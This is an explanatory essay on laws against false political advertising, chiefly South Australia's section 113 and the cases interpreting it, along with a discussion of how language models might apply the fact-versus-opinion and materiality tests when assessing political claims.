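# Rulings on false political advertising, and what they imply for AI systems that judge political claims

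## The laws against false political claims, and what AI systems are asked to do

A truth-in-political-advertising law penalises or corrects false or misleading factual claims in political advertisements. Few places have one. Most democracies punish companies that misdescribe their products and let people sue over damaging lies about themselves, but they leave voters and journalists to judge false claims about matters such as a party's tax plans. Among the exceptions, Britain has banned false statements about a candidate's personal character or conduct since 1895, and the state of South Australia has had a general law on misleading election advertisements since 1985. Under laws like these, officials and judges have had to rule on real advertisements, often during a campaign and with one party certain to resent the decision.

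People now put similar questions to language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Voters ask them whether an advertisement is true, and campaign workers ask them to write one. No statute specifies how wrong a claim must be before a model should object, so the companies that build these systems have to decide.

### The main kinds of regime

The remedies that recur in these laws are withdrawal, which ends publication of an advertisement, and retraction, in which the advertiser publishes a statement that the claim was wrong.

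| Kind of regime | Where | Who decides | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| General law on misleading political advertisements | South Australia, Australian Capital Territory | The electoral commissioner first, then the courts | The commissioner requests a withdrawal or retraction; a court can compel either and impose a fine |
| Law limited to claims about candidates | United Kingdom, Canada | Courts | UK: injunction, criminal penalty, annulled election, three-year ban from office. Canada: fine or prison |
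| State laws on false campaign statements | United States | State commissions and courts | Reprimands, fines and criminal penalties, where the laws have survived |
| Industry self-regulation | New Zealand | The Advertising Standards Authority, an industry body | Withdrawal of the advertisement |
| Fast election courts | Poland, Brazil | Poland: ordinary courts on a 24-hour deadline. Brazil: specialised electoral courts | Poland: a ban on repeating the claim, a correction, an apology, a payment to charity. Brazil: removal, a right of reply, a fine |

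These regimes differ most in what they cover. In Britain, section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983 covers only false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct. It therefore applies to a false claim that a candidate took bribes, but not to a false claim that her party will abolish pensions. The Canadian list is shorter still. It covers false statements that a candidate has committed an offence and false statements about a few biographical facts, such as citizenship, education and professional qualifications (Ng 2025, *Truth in Political Advertising in the ACT*). The Canadian law also requires that the speaker know the statement is false.

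Several American states went further and penalised false campaign statements in general. Courts struck down a number of those laws under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

New Zealand has a criminal provision alongside its industry code. Knowingly false statements meant to influence voters can bring up to two years in prison, but only if they are made on election day or the two days before. Alan Renwick and Michela Palese, British researchers whose work Ng draws on, concluded that the provision has no impact. The advertising code is the rule that campaigners encounter in practice. It requires "truthful presentation" but allows obvious exaggeration that is unlikely to mislead anyone.

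Poland stands out for how quickly its courts must rule. A candidate or election committee that objects to untrue campaign material can apply to a court, which has 24 hours to rule, and an appeal court then has another 24. Brazil has a separate branch of the judiciary for elections, headed by the Superior Electoral Court, which runs the vote and judges disputes about it.

### What section 113 says

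South Australia's provision is section 113 of the Electoral Act 1985, and most later Australian proposals copy it. An advertiser commits an offence if an electoral advertisement contains "a statement purporting to be a statement of fact" and that statement is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The offence has five elements:

1. A person "authorises, causes or permits" the publication. These verbs reach the party official who signs off an advertisement and also, on their plain meaning, the television station that runs it.
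2. The thing published is an electoral advertisement. The Electoral Commission of South Australia (ECSA), whose Commissioner decides complaints under the section, gives the statutory definition: an advertisement containing matter "calculated to affect the result of an election". The medium is irrelevant, so a social media post can qualify as easily as a billboard.
3. The advertisement contains a purported statement of fact. Opinions and predictions fall outside, although the line is often hard to draw.
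4. The statement is both inaccurate and misleading.
5. It is so to a material extent, a threshold that keeps trivial errors outside the section.

Nothing in the list concerns what the advertiser knew or intended. Lawyers call this strict liability. But the Act gives a defence to people who took no part in deciding what the advertisement said and could not reasonably be expected to know that the claim was wrong and misleading. A newspaper that prints a party's copy unread might use that defence, but the party that wrote the copy could not.

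The maximum fine is A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company or other corporate body. In practice the Commissioner is the section's main enforcer, and since a 1997 amendment has been able to ask an advertiser to withdraw the advertisement, publish a retraction or both. ECSA's guidance states that the Commissioner "may require" these steps, but the statute only allows the Commissioner to request them. An advertiser who refuses can keep publishing until the Commissioner obtains a Supreme Court order.

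The section also leaves out much political speech. It does not apply to newspaper articles, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Trust in the electoral system*, a chapter of a committee report on the 2022 federal election. It also does not apply to the informal argument that makes up most of a campaign, so a politician can repeat in conversation a claim that would be an offence on a leaflet.

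### How the law came about

Two earlier federal laws help explain the wording of section 113. For decades, Australian federal law had banned material likely to mislead a voter "in relation to" the casting of a vote. Read broadly, the ban could cover a lie about an opponent's policies, since such a lie may well change how someone votes. But in *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981), the High Court, Australia's highest court, held that the ban protected only the act of recording a choice on the ballot paper, not the process by which a voter arrives at that choice. The ban would therefore cover a leaflet with wrong instructions for numbering the ballot, but not one that invented an opponent's tax plan.

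Parliament responded in 1983 with a much wider ban. As Ng describes it, the new provision made it an offence to print, publish, distribute or broadcast an electoral advertisement containing a statement that was untrue, or that was, or was likely to be, misleading or deceptive. In August 1984 a parliamentary committee called for its repeal, citing the difficulty of separating facts from predictions and opinions, the burden on publishers, and the risk that campaigns would misuse interim injunctions (temporary court orders that can block an advertisement before anyone has proved it false). Parliament repealed the provision that October.

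South Australia legislated the following year, while replacing its whole electoral statute, and its drafters had evidently studied the federal failure. Section 113 covered only purported statements of fact and required material inaccuracy as well as a likelihood of misleading, whereas the federal law had covered any "untrue" statement and any statement merely likely to mislead. A separate section dealt with misleading people about how to fill in the ballot, so no court could repeat the reasoning of *Evans* and limit section 113 to the mechanics of voting. The redraft did less for publishers, who gained a defence although the offence still covers anyone who "permits" publication.

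Chris Sumner, the attorney-general who introduced the South Australian law, told Ng that it had passed without controversy. He recalled people asking him why politics should have looser rules than selling a used car. Supporters of these laws still make that comparison, but it has a weakness, which Australia's consumer regulator pointed out to the federal committee. A sale involves a definite product and definite promises about it, while political argument is largely about ideas and opinions, where there is much less to check. The comparison therefore supports a law about factual claims, such as section 113, better than it supports a law about honesty in politics generally.

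### Where reform stands in Australia

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which includes Canberra, the national capital, is the only other Australian jurisdiction to have adopted such a law. Its parliament passed a close copy of section 113 in August 2020. The vote was unanimous, according to *Voters want truth in political advertising. Will our politicians listen?* (The New Daily, 2026), an opinion piece by Bill Browne of the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for these laws. The offence took effect on 1 July 2021, and the first general election held under it was in October 2024.

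Federal law has changed little since *Evans*. The Australian Electoral Commission's *FAQ* (2023) states that the commission has only limited powers over the truth of electoral advertising, and the offence it cites still depends on the phrase "the casting of a vote". The meaning of that phrase was again one of the questions before the Federal Court of Australia in *Garbett v Liu* (2019), a dispute over campaign signs.

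The most serious attempt to change this came in November 2024, when the Labor government introduced the Electoral Communications Bill. It borrowed South Australia's test, "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent", and extended it to fake images and recordings of candidates. Unlike in South Australia, complaints would have gone to a new panel inside the electoral commission, chaired by a retired Federal Court judge, with at least three members deciding each case. The panel could have requested remedial action or applied to the Federal Court for an injunction. This would have kept the electoral commissioner out of the judging. Commissioners outside South Australia told Ng they feared that policing truth would damage their reputation for impartiality and distract them from running the election. The bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2025 election.

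The states are divided on whether to outlaw false political advertising. A Victorian parliamentary committee rejected such a law in 2010, then recommended one in 2021 and again in 2024. A New South Wales committee concluded in 2024 that such a law would be hard to implement and would not work. In September 2026, the Tasmanian Greens (2026) proposed an offence of misleading electoral advertising, as an amendment to an electoral bill already before parliament.

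New South Wales reopened the question in November 2026, after 31,537 people signed a petition for a law, well above the 20,000 needed to force a parliamentary debate. Neither the Labor government nor the opposition Coalition committed to legislating, as The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reported. The state votes in March 2027, apparently without such a law. (The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, which backed the petition, so its account of a missed opportunity is a campaigner's account. The signatures and the lack of a commitment are not in much doubt.)

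Much of the recent pressure comes from AI-generated advertisements. The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026) lists examples from several states, including a Victorian Liberal campaign built on the rumour that the Labor premier naps during the working day. South Australia has addressed such material in new provisions separate from section 113. One prohibits AI-generated electoral advertising that shows a simulated person doing something the real person did not do, and another requires AI-generated advertisements to carry a statement of their origin. Section 113 still applies if an advertisement complies with both provisions but makes a false claim, such as one about the state budget.

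### Three tasks for a language model

In an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults, 8% said they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of those, 71% had used a chatbot to check whether something they had heard or read about a candidate or issue was accurate, according to Lee (2026, *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*). Together, these figures mean that nearly 6% of adults had used a chatbot to fact-check claims about the election.

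Some also want advice on how to vote. This is a different request, because no evidence could show a recommendation to be true or false. In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court banned chatbots from giving such advice. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, considers the ban too broad.

Requests that do depend on whether a claim is true come in three forms. Suppose an advertisement says a party plans a "death tax" (a tax on inheritances), a claim that has featured in Australian scare campaigns.

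A voter may ask a model whether the charge is true. The model can give a verdict, which is a statement that the claim is true, false or something in between, or it can abstain, which means saying that the evidence does not allow a verdict. The nearest legal counterpart is the Commissioner's decision on a complaint. But the Commissioner has to decide whether an advertisement breaches section 113, and can dismiss a complaint because the claim is an opinion or the error is trivial, without finding that the claim is true. A voter who asks "is this true?" expects an answer to that question, and may well take anything short of "false" as an endorsement.

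Someone on the rival campaign may ask the model to write the death-tax advertisement, and the model then has to help or refuse. A refusal is a model's declining to write, repeat or assess a political claim. It differs from an abstention, which a model gives after assessing the evidence and finding it insufficient, because a model may refuse without assessing any evidence. Australian law has no close parallel to refusal, since neither section 113 nor its ACT copy requires advertisers to seek approval before publishing. A model refuses before there is any advertisement to complain about, and often before it has any way to tell whether the text is for a leaflet, a novel or a school exercise.

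The last task is labelling claims already in circulation. A social media company may use a model to scan posts and attach a label, which is a notice displayed with a claim. A label is milder than a withdrawal because the claim stays up. It differs from a retraction because the correction comes from someone other than the advertiser, who may go on insisting that the claim is right. Ireland's Electoral Reform Act 2022 provides for a version of this, in the form of orders requiring a platform to state that a piece of content is under investigation, but by late 2024 the government had not brought that part of the Act into force. South Australia now requires a different kind of label on AI-generated advertisements, which discloses how the advertisement was made but not whether its claims are true.

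## Telling statements of fact from opinions and predictions

Section 113 covers only purported statements of fact, so a complaint about an opinion fails, however unfair the opinion. People who work with these laws seem content with this restriction. The Susan McKinnon Foundation's *‘Truth in Political Advertising’ Laws* draws on 34 interviews, concentrated in South Australia, with premiers, electoral commissioners, party officials and others. It recommends that such laws continue to cover only statements of fact, not opinions or predictions.

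Campaign language rarely separates fact from opinion clearly. "Soft on crime" sounds like an opinion, but a voter may take it to mean that the candidate opposed longer sentences, which can be checked against the parliamentary record. South Australian judges have borrowed a test from defamation law to classify such phrases.

### The test from defamation law

Defamation law gives people who voice honest opinions on matters of public interest a defence called fair comment. The defence does not cover false statements of fact, so courts have had well over a century of practice in telling fact from opinion. The most relevant Australian case is the High Court's *Channel Seven Adelaide Pty Ltd v Manock* (2007), which arose from a short television promotion for an upcoming programme about a murder case. The presenter promised new facts, including "the evidence they kept to themselves", while the screen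 showed a picture of Colin Manock, a forensic pathologist who had testified for the prosecution. Manock sued, arguing that the broadcast accused him of deliberately concealing evidence. The channel pleaded fair comment.

The court rejected that defence. Chief Justice Gleeson explained that people are more likely to recognise a statement as opinion if the facts behind it are "identified or identifiable". Readers who see the grounds for a conclusion can tell that the writer inferred it, and can reject the inference, but readers who see only the conclusion tend to assume that the writer knows something they don't. The other judges made the same point by quoting an old textbook on libel, which treats an inference as comment if the writer sets out the facts first, but treats a "bare inference" as an allegation of fact.

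The writer can state the facts behind an opinion in full, refer to them clearly, or leave them out if the audience already knows them. The court quoted the English judge David Eady, who had illustrated this with opinions that a politician is unfit for office. A writer can say that a minister is unfit because he lied to the House of Commons, which states the fact, or because of what he said there last week, which refers to it. If everyone knows that a man pleaded guilty to perjury, the writer can simply call him unfit.

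Under this test, the grammar of a statement does little to decide whether it is fact or opinion. Even an explicit allegation of fact can count as comment if readers would take it as an inference from other facts in the same text. Words such as "untrustworthy" or "cruel" look like opinions but may contain factual accusations. Judges ask how an ordinary reasonable reader would understand the words, and they allow for the medium. A television viewer hears a sentence once and cannot go back to separate fact from comment. Gleeson agreed that brief advertisements, which are designed for impact, are sometimes hard to defend as fair comment, and most political advertisements are brief.

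Channel Seven's promotion met almost none of the requirements for comment. Its claim that Manock had kept evidence to himself was a factual one, and the supposed grounds for it were in a programme that viewers had not yet seen. The phrase saying that the data, dates and documents "don't add up" did suggest an evaluation, but the judges found it too mixed up with factual claims to count as comment.

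Gleeson applied a strict version of the rule, under which a statement counts as comment only if its factual basis is clear. The other judges mentioned a milder version, under which missing facts only make a statement look more like an assertion of fact. They did not choose between the two because the channel lost under both.

### "Soft on crime"

*Hanna v Sibbons* (2010) brought this test into election law. Kris Hanna, an independent, had lost his seat in the South Australian parliament to Labor's Alan Sibbons, and he asked the Court of Disputed Returns to overturn the result. He complained about four sets of Labor leaflets that called him soft on crime, drugs and "hoons" (Australian slang for reckless drivers). Labor had backed these labels with excerpts from his speeches in Hansard, the official record of parliament. In one excerpt he opposed longer prison terms for violent offences. Hanna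 objected that, in context, he had opposed them because they would do little to reduce crime.

Hanna's challenge failed. Justice Vanstone applied *Manock* and held that the leaflets expressed opinions. In her view, Hanna was disputing the conclusion Labor had drawn from his words. The leaflets quoted those words, so voters could decide whether they justified the label. Anyone who suspected that context was missing could check Hansard, which was public.

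Her reasoning is more convincing about the label than about the context. Few voters will look up a parliamentary speech because of a leaflet in the letterbox, and the High Court had given Channel Seven no credit for the chance that viewers might watch the later programme. The cases do differ, because Labor printed Hanna's actual words while Channel Seven held its facts back. Still, an accurate quotation can give a false idea of why the speaker said it, and under *Hanna* the voter has to find that out.

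Suppose Labor had printed only the words "Kris Hanna is soft on crime". Voters would have seen no reasons for the label, but might well have assumed that Labor had some. Under the strict version of the rule, the label would be an assertion of fact, roughly that Hanna's record shows leniency towards criminals. Labor might still win, because a complainant would have to show that the assertion was inaccurate, and Labor could defend it with the speeches it had left off the leaflet. Labor might also argue that local voters knew Hanna's views well enough to recognise the label as a comment on them.

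Suppose instead that Labor had invented a quotation in which Hanna promised to release violent offenders. The label would still look like an inference, and readers could follow the reasoning, but the inference would be based on a lie. In defamation law, fair comment protects only comment on true facts. Section 113 applies more directly, because the claim that Hanna spoke those words is itself a purported statement of fact. The Commissioner could act on the fake quotation without deciding whether Hanna was soft on crime.

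The borrowed test does not fit section 113 perfectly. In defamation, a broadcaster that relies on fair comment has to make the comment recognisable as comment, so it loses if the audience could not tell that it was comment. Under section 113, the complainant has to show that the words purport to be fact. A phrase that ordinary readers could fairly take either way should therefore fall outside the section, even though a broadcaster might lose a defamation case over it.

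### The $302 energy saving

ECSA's *After the election*, a chapter of its report on the 2022 state election, excludes predictions along with opinions because "neither a person's opinion nor the future can be proven". That seems right, though incomplete. Nobody could have known in March 2018 what South Australians would be paying for electricity in 2022.

Yet that month the Commissioner, Mick Sherry, ruled on an advertisement about exactly that. The opposition Liberals claimed that their energy plan, which included subsidised household batteries and a new transmission link to New South Wales, would cut the average household's power costs by $302 a year by 2021–22. They cited modelling by the consultancy ACIL Allen, but only $60 to $70 of the modelled saving came from the party's measures, according to InDaily's *Marshall doubles down on energy claims as Electoral Commissioner flexes muscles*.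 Sherry wrote that around $230 would come "whether the plan is implemented or not", and noted that the Liberal leader, Steven Marshall, appeared to have conceded the point the previous October. Sherry asked for a retraction and a correction.

Marshall refused. He told reporters that the Commissioner was "not disputing the $302 figure", and he was right, because Sherry was disputing who could take credit for the saving. Voters would naturally think they would get the $302 only because of the plan. Sherry's letter called this an "at least implied statement of fact", according to pv magazine Australia's *Liberal Steven Marshall wrong on power price claim, ordered to print retraction* (2018).

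The implied statement is also about the future, since it compares prices under the plan with prices without it. Sherry could still rule on it because the Liberals had tied their number to a document. He could compare the advertisement with the modelling and see that they did not match, without making a forecast. If a second consultancy had attributed the full $302 to the plan, he would have had to choose between two forecasts, and ECSA's own rule suggests that he should then have declined to rule.

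Awkwardly, this makes a party that invents a number harder to challenge than one that cites modelling, because complainants can check the modelling. The reasoning in *Manock* suggests a partial remedy. A bare conclusion implies that the speaker has facts to support it, and a figure as exact as $302 implies that somebody did a calculation. A commissioner could determine whether anybody did, since that is a question about the past. The 2018 ruling did not have to go that far, because the calculation existed and contradicted the advertisement.

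### What an opponent is planning

ECSA has treated statements of intention much like predictions, and its report on the 2010 election placed them outside section 113. The exclusion makes sense for a party's own promises, since outsiders can hardly prove that the party does not mean them. A claim about an opponent's plans is easier to test, because it asserts that a particular party already has a plan.

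Labor retracted a claim of its own on the day the energy finding became public. Alex Gallacher, a Labor member of the federal Senate, had authorised a flyer about "the Libs" and their "secret plan to cut $557 million" from South Australia's share of the GST, a national sales tax whose revenue goes to the states. Sherry found that the flyer implied that "the Libs" included the South Australian Liberals, and Marshall in particular, InDaily reported. This let him rule on who was supposedly involved without investigating whether the federal government had a secret plan. Gallacher accepted that the statement was inaccurate and misleading and withdrew it, according to SBS's *SA parties chided for 'misleading' claims*.

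In 2021 the Liberals distributed a flyer warning that dozens of properties would face demolition under "Labor's plan to extend the O-Bahn", Adelaide's guided busway. The demolition was a prediction, and it may well have been a good one, since a government department had already concluded that an extension would destroy too many homes and trees. But the flyer took for granted that Labor planned an extension, and there was no evidence of such a plan. On that basis, Sherry found the flyer inaccurate and misleading to a material extent and asked for corrections, without needing to estimate how many homes an extension would destroy.

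Claims about secret plans are harder to judge, because secrecy could explain the lack of evidence. In May 2021 the Labor leader, Peter Malinauskas, wrote on Facebook that the Liberal government was "secretly planning" to cut more doctors and nurses. At Sherry's request he later posted a retraction, which stated that the claim was incorrect and that his office did not have enough evidence for it. These admissions are different, because a government would deny planning cuts whether or not it was planning them. The lack of evidence therefore shows that the accusation was unsupported, but not that it was false. Section 113 applies only to inaccurate statements, but in practice an advertiser who alleges a secret plan without evidence seems likely to lose.

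Rewording an accusation can also change it from a statement of fact into a prediction or an opinion. "Labor plans a death tax" is a statement of fact about Labor's plans. "Labor will bring in a death tax" is grammatically a prediction, although most voters would hear the same accusation. "You can't trust Labor not to bring in a death tax" is an opinion about trust. A campaign lawyer could reword the accusation as a doubt without losing much of its force.

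### Facts inside slogans

Sometimes a statement of opinion contains a noun phrase that implies a factual claim. Before a 2024 by-election in the Adelaide seat of Dunstan, the Liberals advertised that "SA Labor's new GP patient tax" was bad news for the health system and for voters' finances. (A GP is a family doctor.) Whether a tax is bad news is a matter of opinion, but the phrase also presupposes that the tax exists and that Labor is responsible for it, which anyone can check. The Commissioner found a breach, and the Liberals posted a withdrawal less than an hour before the polls closed, according to AAP's *Utterly remarkable intervention on eve of by election*.

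An adverb can make a claim checkable. In 2022 Labor advertised that ambulance ramping, the queuing of ambulances outside full emergency departments, was "worse than ever". The Liberals objected that this was untrue, as The Point's *South Australians have truth in political advertising laws* (2026) recounts. The word "ever" turns what could pass for a general complaint into a comparison with every earlier period, which figures for the time ambulances spend waiting can settle. If Labor had written that the government had failed the state's hospitals, it would have made no such comparison. ECSA's 2010 report put broad claims of past success or failure outside the section.

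### How a model could apply the test

A language model checking a political claim can start as these decisions do, by separating the checkable premises from the evaluation. In the 2018 campaign, for example, the Liberals claimed in robocalls (automated phone calls) that the Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, had proposed raising the GST from 10 to 15 per cent, and Marshall added that Weatherill was "addicted to increasing taxes". Weatherill replied that raising the GST was impossible because the state had no constitutional power to do it.

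The claim that Weatherill proposed the tax increase can be checked, and he might have done so during an earlier national debate about tax. His reply that a premier cannot enact the increase, even if correct, does not refute the claim, because a premier can still propose it. Marshall's word "addicted" expresses an opinion. A model should judge whether Weatherill proposed the increase, mention the limit on a premier's power as context, and explain that the evidence cannot settle whether a politician is too fond of taxes.

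The model should be less lenient towards a conclusion that comes with no support. If a user asks about the bare claim that Hanna is soft on crime, the model should follow *Manock* and treat the claim as an assertion that something in Hanna's record justifies it, rather than simply reply that it is a matter of opinion. The model should then look for that justification and report what it finds, or say that it found nothing. It need not declare the label itself true or false.

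A court usually has the whole advertisement in front of it, as Vanstone had the leaflets, but an AI model may not. A voter who has read one of the leaflets may type only "is Hanna soft on crime?", leaving out the quotation that made the label a comment. A model that judges the question as typed may be judging a claim that Labor never made, so it should ask for the advertisement or try to find it.

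One objection is that somebody has to choose the premises, and the choice can decide the verdict. Marshall wanted to discuss whether prices would fall by $302, but Sherry ruled on whether the plan would cause the fall. Hanna wanted the court to consider why he had opposed a law, but Vanstone thought it enough that voters could read what Hanna had said and look up the rest. In both disputes, the losing side would have done better if the decision-maker had started from a different premise.

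The cases do limit the choice. Judges have to start from what an ordinary reader would take from the advertisement, including what it implies or assumes but excluding strained readings. Where the advertiser has cited a source, as the Liberals did, the decision-maker can test the claim against that source and need not look for a less favourable one. A commissioner must decide whether there was a breach, but a model can state which premises it has checked and give a separate verdict on each. It could have told a South Australian voter that the $302 matched the Liberals' modelling and that most of it would have come without their plan. That answer would have met Marshall's objection without misleading the voter. On Hanna's leaflet, it could have confirmed the quotation and added his reason for opposing the law.

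These judgments still involve some discretion. Some readers of Gallacher's flyer might have taken "the Libs" to mean the federal party, and Sherry had to decide that enough readers would think of Marshall. A model that supplies the missing context for Hanna's speech must also decide how much to supply, and whether it would do the same for Sibbons.

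## How false a claim must be: inaccurate, misleading and material

A complaint under section 113 must show that an advertisement makes a statement of fact, and that the statement is inaccurate and misleading to a material extent. Pender (2022), in *Regulating Truth and Lies in Political Advertising*, applies "to a material extent" to both inaccurate and misleading, so the error and the false impression must each be material.

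People often replace the "and" in this test with "or". ECSA keeps the "and" in its guidance, but The Point describes the Commissioner as judging whether material is "inaccurate or misleading", and Ng's summary of the case law also uses "or". With "or", the section would also cover true statements that give a false impression and mistakes that mislead nobody.

There is similar confusion about the federal ban of 1983. Ng's comparison of the laws lists it as covering statements that were "untrue, misleading or deceptive", which suggests that one fault was enough. But the provision, which Pender reproduces, joins "untrue" to "misleading or deceptive" with "and", so the federal ban also required both faults. South Australia mainly changed the test by limiting it to purported statements of fact and adding a materiality threshold.

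### Inaccurate: what the Liberals said about schools

In 1993 Labor ran a television advertisement in South Australia about the state's Liberals, then led by Dean Brown. It began "The fact is the Brown Liberals have stated" that any school with fewer than 300 students "will be subject to closure", and added that the state had 363 such schools. A court fined Labor's state secretary over the advertisement, according to the Australia Institute's *Truth in political advertising* (2024). The appeal against the conviction, *Cameron v Becker* (1995), also settled that section 113 was constitutional.

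Labor had based the claim on a radio interview with a Liberal spokesman, Mr Lucas, who had said that the Liberals were "certainly not going to be closing two hundred schools". He added that a few very small schools might close, as would happen under either party, but "we're not going to be looking at schools with three hundred students".

In the Supreme Court, Justice Olsson took "inaccurate" to mean incorrect, and found the advertisement "patently inconsistent" with what Lucas had said in the interview. Because Labor had reported a statement instead of predicting a closure, the judge could decide the point from a record of the interview, without working out what a Liberal government would do to small schools.

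Lucas had conceded that some schools would close, and an advertisement that reported this concession would have been accurate. Labor turned it into a rule with a cut-off of 300 students, the size of school he had ruled out. Even if the count of 363 schools was right, it only made the false report more alarming.

Pender considers an argument that "inaccurate" is too broad a word, because it could cover claims that are merely inexact or partly mistaken, whereas "untrue" suggests a more basic falsity. Olsson's definition has the same problem, since an inexact figure is also incorrect. In 2021, Peter Malinauskas posted a claim about secret plans to cut "even more" doctors and nurses. Ng reports that the Auditor-General had counted fewer nurses in 2020 than in 2019, though not fewer than in 2018, and had found no fall in the number of doctors. "Even more" was therefore defensible for nurses over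 one year but wrong for doctors. If "inaccurate" were the only test, almost any campaign claim with a number in it would be at risk of an adverse ruling.

### Misleading: a vote for an independent

A statement is misleading if it is likely to lead people into error. *King v Electoral Commissioner* (1998) concerned a Liberal advertisement in *The Advertiser*, an Adelaide newspaper, during the 1997 state election. The advertisement said that a vote for Labor would make its leader, Mike Rann, premier, and that a vote for an independent or for the Democrats, a minor party, would do the same "thanks to preferences".

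South Australians number the candidates in order of preference. If nobody has a majority of first preferences, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass each of that candidate's ballots to the remaining candidate the voter ranked next. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a seat, with 420 first preferences for the Liberal, 400 for Labor and 180 for an independent. The independent is eliminated. If 100 of the independent's voters ranked the Liberal above Labor and the other 80 did the reverse, the Liberal wins by 520 to 480, with the help of 100 people who gave the independent their first preference.

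Justice Prior found the advertisement incorrect, because voting for an independent or a Democrat did not give voters Rann through preferences. He also found it misleading, because it gave the impression that preferences "will automatically flow to Labor", although each voter decides where their preferences go. Ng notes that there was no deal to send them to Labor, and the Australia Institute says some independents had recommended the Liberals ahead of Labor.

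The two findings rest on the same facts but are different. The advertisement was inaccurate because the electoral system does not work as the Liberals described, and misleading because of how it could affect readers. A Liberal supporter who liked a local independent might have abandoned that candidate for fear of helping Rann, although ranking the independent first and the Liberal second would have kept their preferences from helping him. A voter who already understood the system would have spotted the error and lost nothing by it.

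This tactic is much older than the case. Pender notes that one of the petitions in *Evans v Crichton-Browne* (1981) concerned advertisements claiming that votes for the Democrats were effectively votes for Labor. It failed because federal law protected only the act of casting a vote. Victoria's law had the same limit. A 2010 Victorian parliamentary inquiry heard of complaints from the 2006 state election about claims that a vote for Craig Ingram or Russell Savage, independents in separate seats, was a vote for Labor. The state's electoral commissioner called claims of this kind his office's "major concern". Section 113 gave Prior a way to condemn such claims, which the federal and Victorian laws did not provide.

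### How much of the advertisement counts

A complainant will naturally quote the worst line of an advertisement, but the Commissioner has to judge that line together with the words and pictures around it. These may supply a date, a source or a qualification that removes the false impression. In 2022 the Commissioner cleared advertisements about the closure of the Repat, a former veterans' hospital in Adelaide, after reading them "in their full context".

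Judging a claim in its full context is fair to advertisers, but it assumes that people take in the whole advertisement. Many see only the headline of a leaflet or a few seconds of a video. If a party puts a false claim in large type and corrects it in small type underneath, the leaflet as a whole is accurate but still misleads most of its audience. A sensible reading of "context" would therefore include only what an ordinary viewer is likely to notice.

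In 2024, the Australian Capital Territory's electoral commissioner upheld a complaint about an altered quotation, despite its context. A Labor advertisement had quoted Leanne Castley, deputy leader of the territory's Liberals, as saying that "women should definitely not be allowed abortions". According to Ng, her actual position was that women should not "readily be able to obtain" an abortion on request.

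The ACT Electoral Commission's *Misleading electoral advertising* requires a complainant to identify the disputed element of the advertisement and supply detailed evidence against it. Both steps are simple for a misquotation, because the disputed element is the quotation and the evidence is what the person actually said.

Labor's version replaced "readily", which is about ease of access, with "allowed", which is about permission. Someone who wants abortion to be legal but only after a waiting period could agree with Castley's statement but not with Labor's version of it. Someone who wants a complete ban could agree with both. Her words were therefore consistent with the view Labor attributed to her, but did not express it.

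The Labor leaflets in *Hanna v Sibbons* printed Hanna's own words beside the "soft on crime" label. ACT Labor could have done the same by printing Castley's position as she gave it and calling it extreme. Instead, it changed her words, which removed the evidence readers needed to judge for themselves and substituted a factual claim.

### Material: does the error matter?

Courts had settled what "material" meant before anyone applied the word to elections. In *Dela Cruz*, a 1992 immigration case, Federal Court judges explained that a false particular is material if it is "of moment or of significance" and not trivial. The ruling in *Cameron* is consistent with this definition. Olsson called the schools advertisement "a gross distortion" of what Lucas had said, and found it materially inaccurate and misleading without considering whether it had changed the election result.

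Ng describes a decision about an advertisement that claimed overspending of $5 million when the true figure was $3.8 million. The claim was almost a third too high, but the complaint failed because the error was not material. The Liberals' $302 energy claim, by contrast, overstated the effect of their plan by a factor of more than four. The two cases also differ in how much the correction matters to the advertisement's basic point. Overspending of $3.8 million is still overspending by millions, but the $60 to $70 that the energy plan itself would have saved is a much weaker reason to vote for it.

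*Featherston v Tully* (2002) points towards a stricter test. A candidate had issued advertisements and how-to-vote cards denying that he would ever contemplate supporting a Labor government. After the election produced a hung parliament, he supported a Labor minority government. The court found no breach. His statements were mostly about his intentions and were not misleading when he issued them. But Justice Bleby also interpreted "material extent" to mean that the statements had to be such that electors "did not in fact have a fair and free opportunity" of choosing the candidate whom the majority might prefer.

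Read strictly, Bleby's wording would make section 113 almost useless against ordinary campaign falsehoods, because one false leaflet among hundreds of accurate ones rarely deprives an electorate of a free choice. The wording seems better suited to deciding whether an election should stand than whether an advertiser has committed an offence.

In *King*, Prior held that the advertisement breached section 113 but that it neither affected the election result nor was likely to, and he left the result in place. An advertisement can therefore be materially misleading without changing who wins.

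Ng offers a reading of *Featherston* that fits better with *King*. Citing an article by Ravi Baltutis, Ng describes materiality as a question of whether deceit has probably misled "a substantial number of electors", without asking how the election would otherwise have ended. A commissioner can estimate this from the claim and its likely audience. It is still a harder question than the one in *Cameron*, because a leaflet that grossly misrepresents an opponent might reach only a few hundred people.

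The Commission does not seem to apply the strict test in practice. In 2014 the Labor premier, Jay Weatherill, posted on Facebook that shoppers could "rest assured" about eggs with South Australia's free-range accreditation, thanks to a new code of conduct. The code was not yet in operation, and the Commission required Labor to correct the post and publish a retraction, even though the error was very unlikely to have deprived anyone of a free choice of government.

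### The attempt to drop the threshold

After a 2009 by-election in the seat of Frome, the Commissioner asked for the materiality requirement to be removed. The Commissioner thought that proving a misleading advertisement would affect the outcome was an "onerous burden" and a distraction from running the election. Without the requirement, the office could judge electoral material "based on accuracy alone". The requirement is still in the section.

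*King* had already rejected the burden described in this complaint, so nobody had to prove an effect on the outcome to establish a breach. The Commissioner's mistake was partly understandable, because *Featherston* was more recent and its wording can easily be read as requiring that proof. A clearer definition would have answered most of the objection without removing the threshold.

A better argument for the change is that a commissioner who decides a $1.2 million error is unimportant is judging what voters care about, and the party that loses the ruling may see that judgment as political. Checking a figure against a budget paper involves much less discretion.

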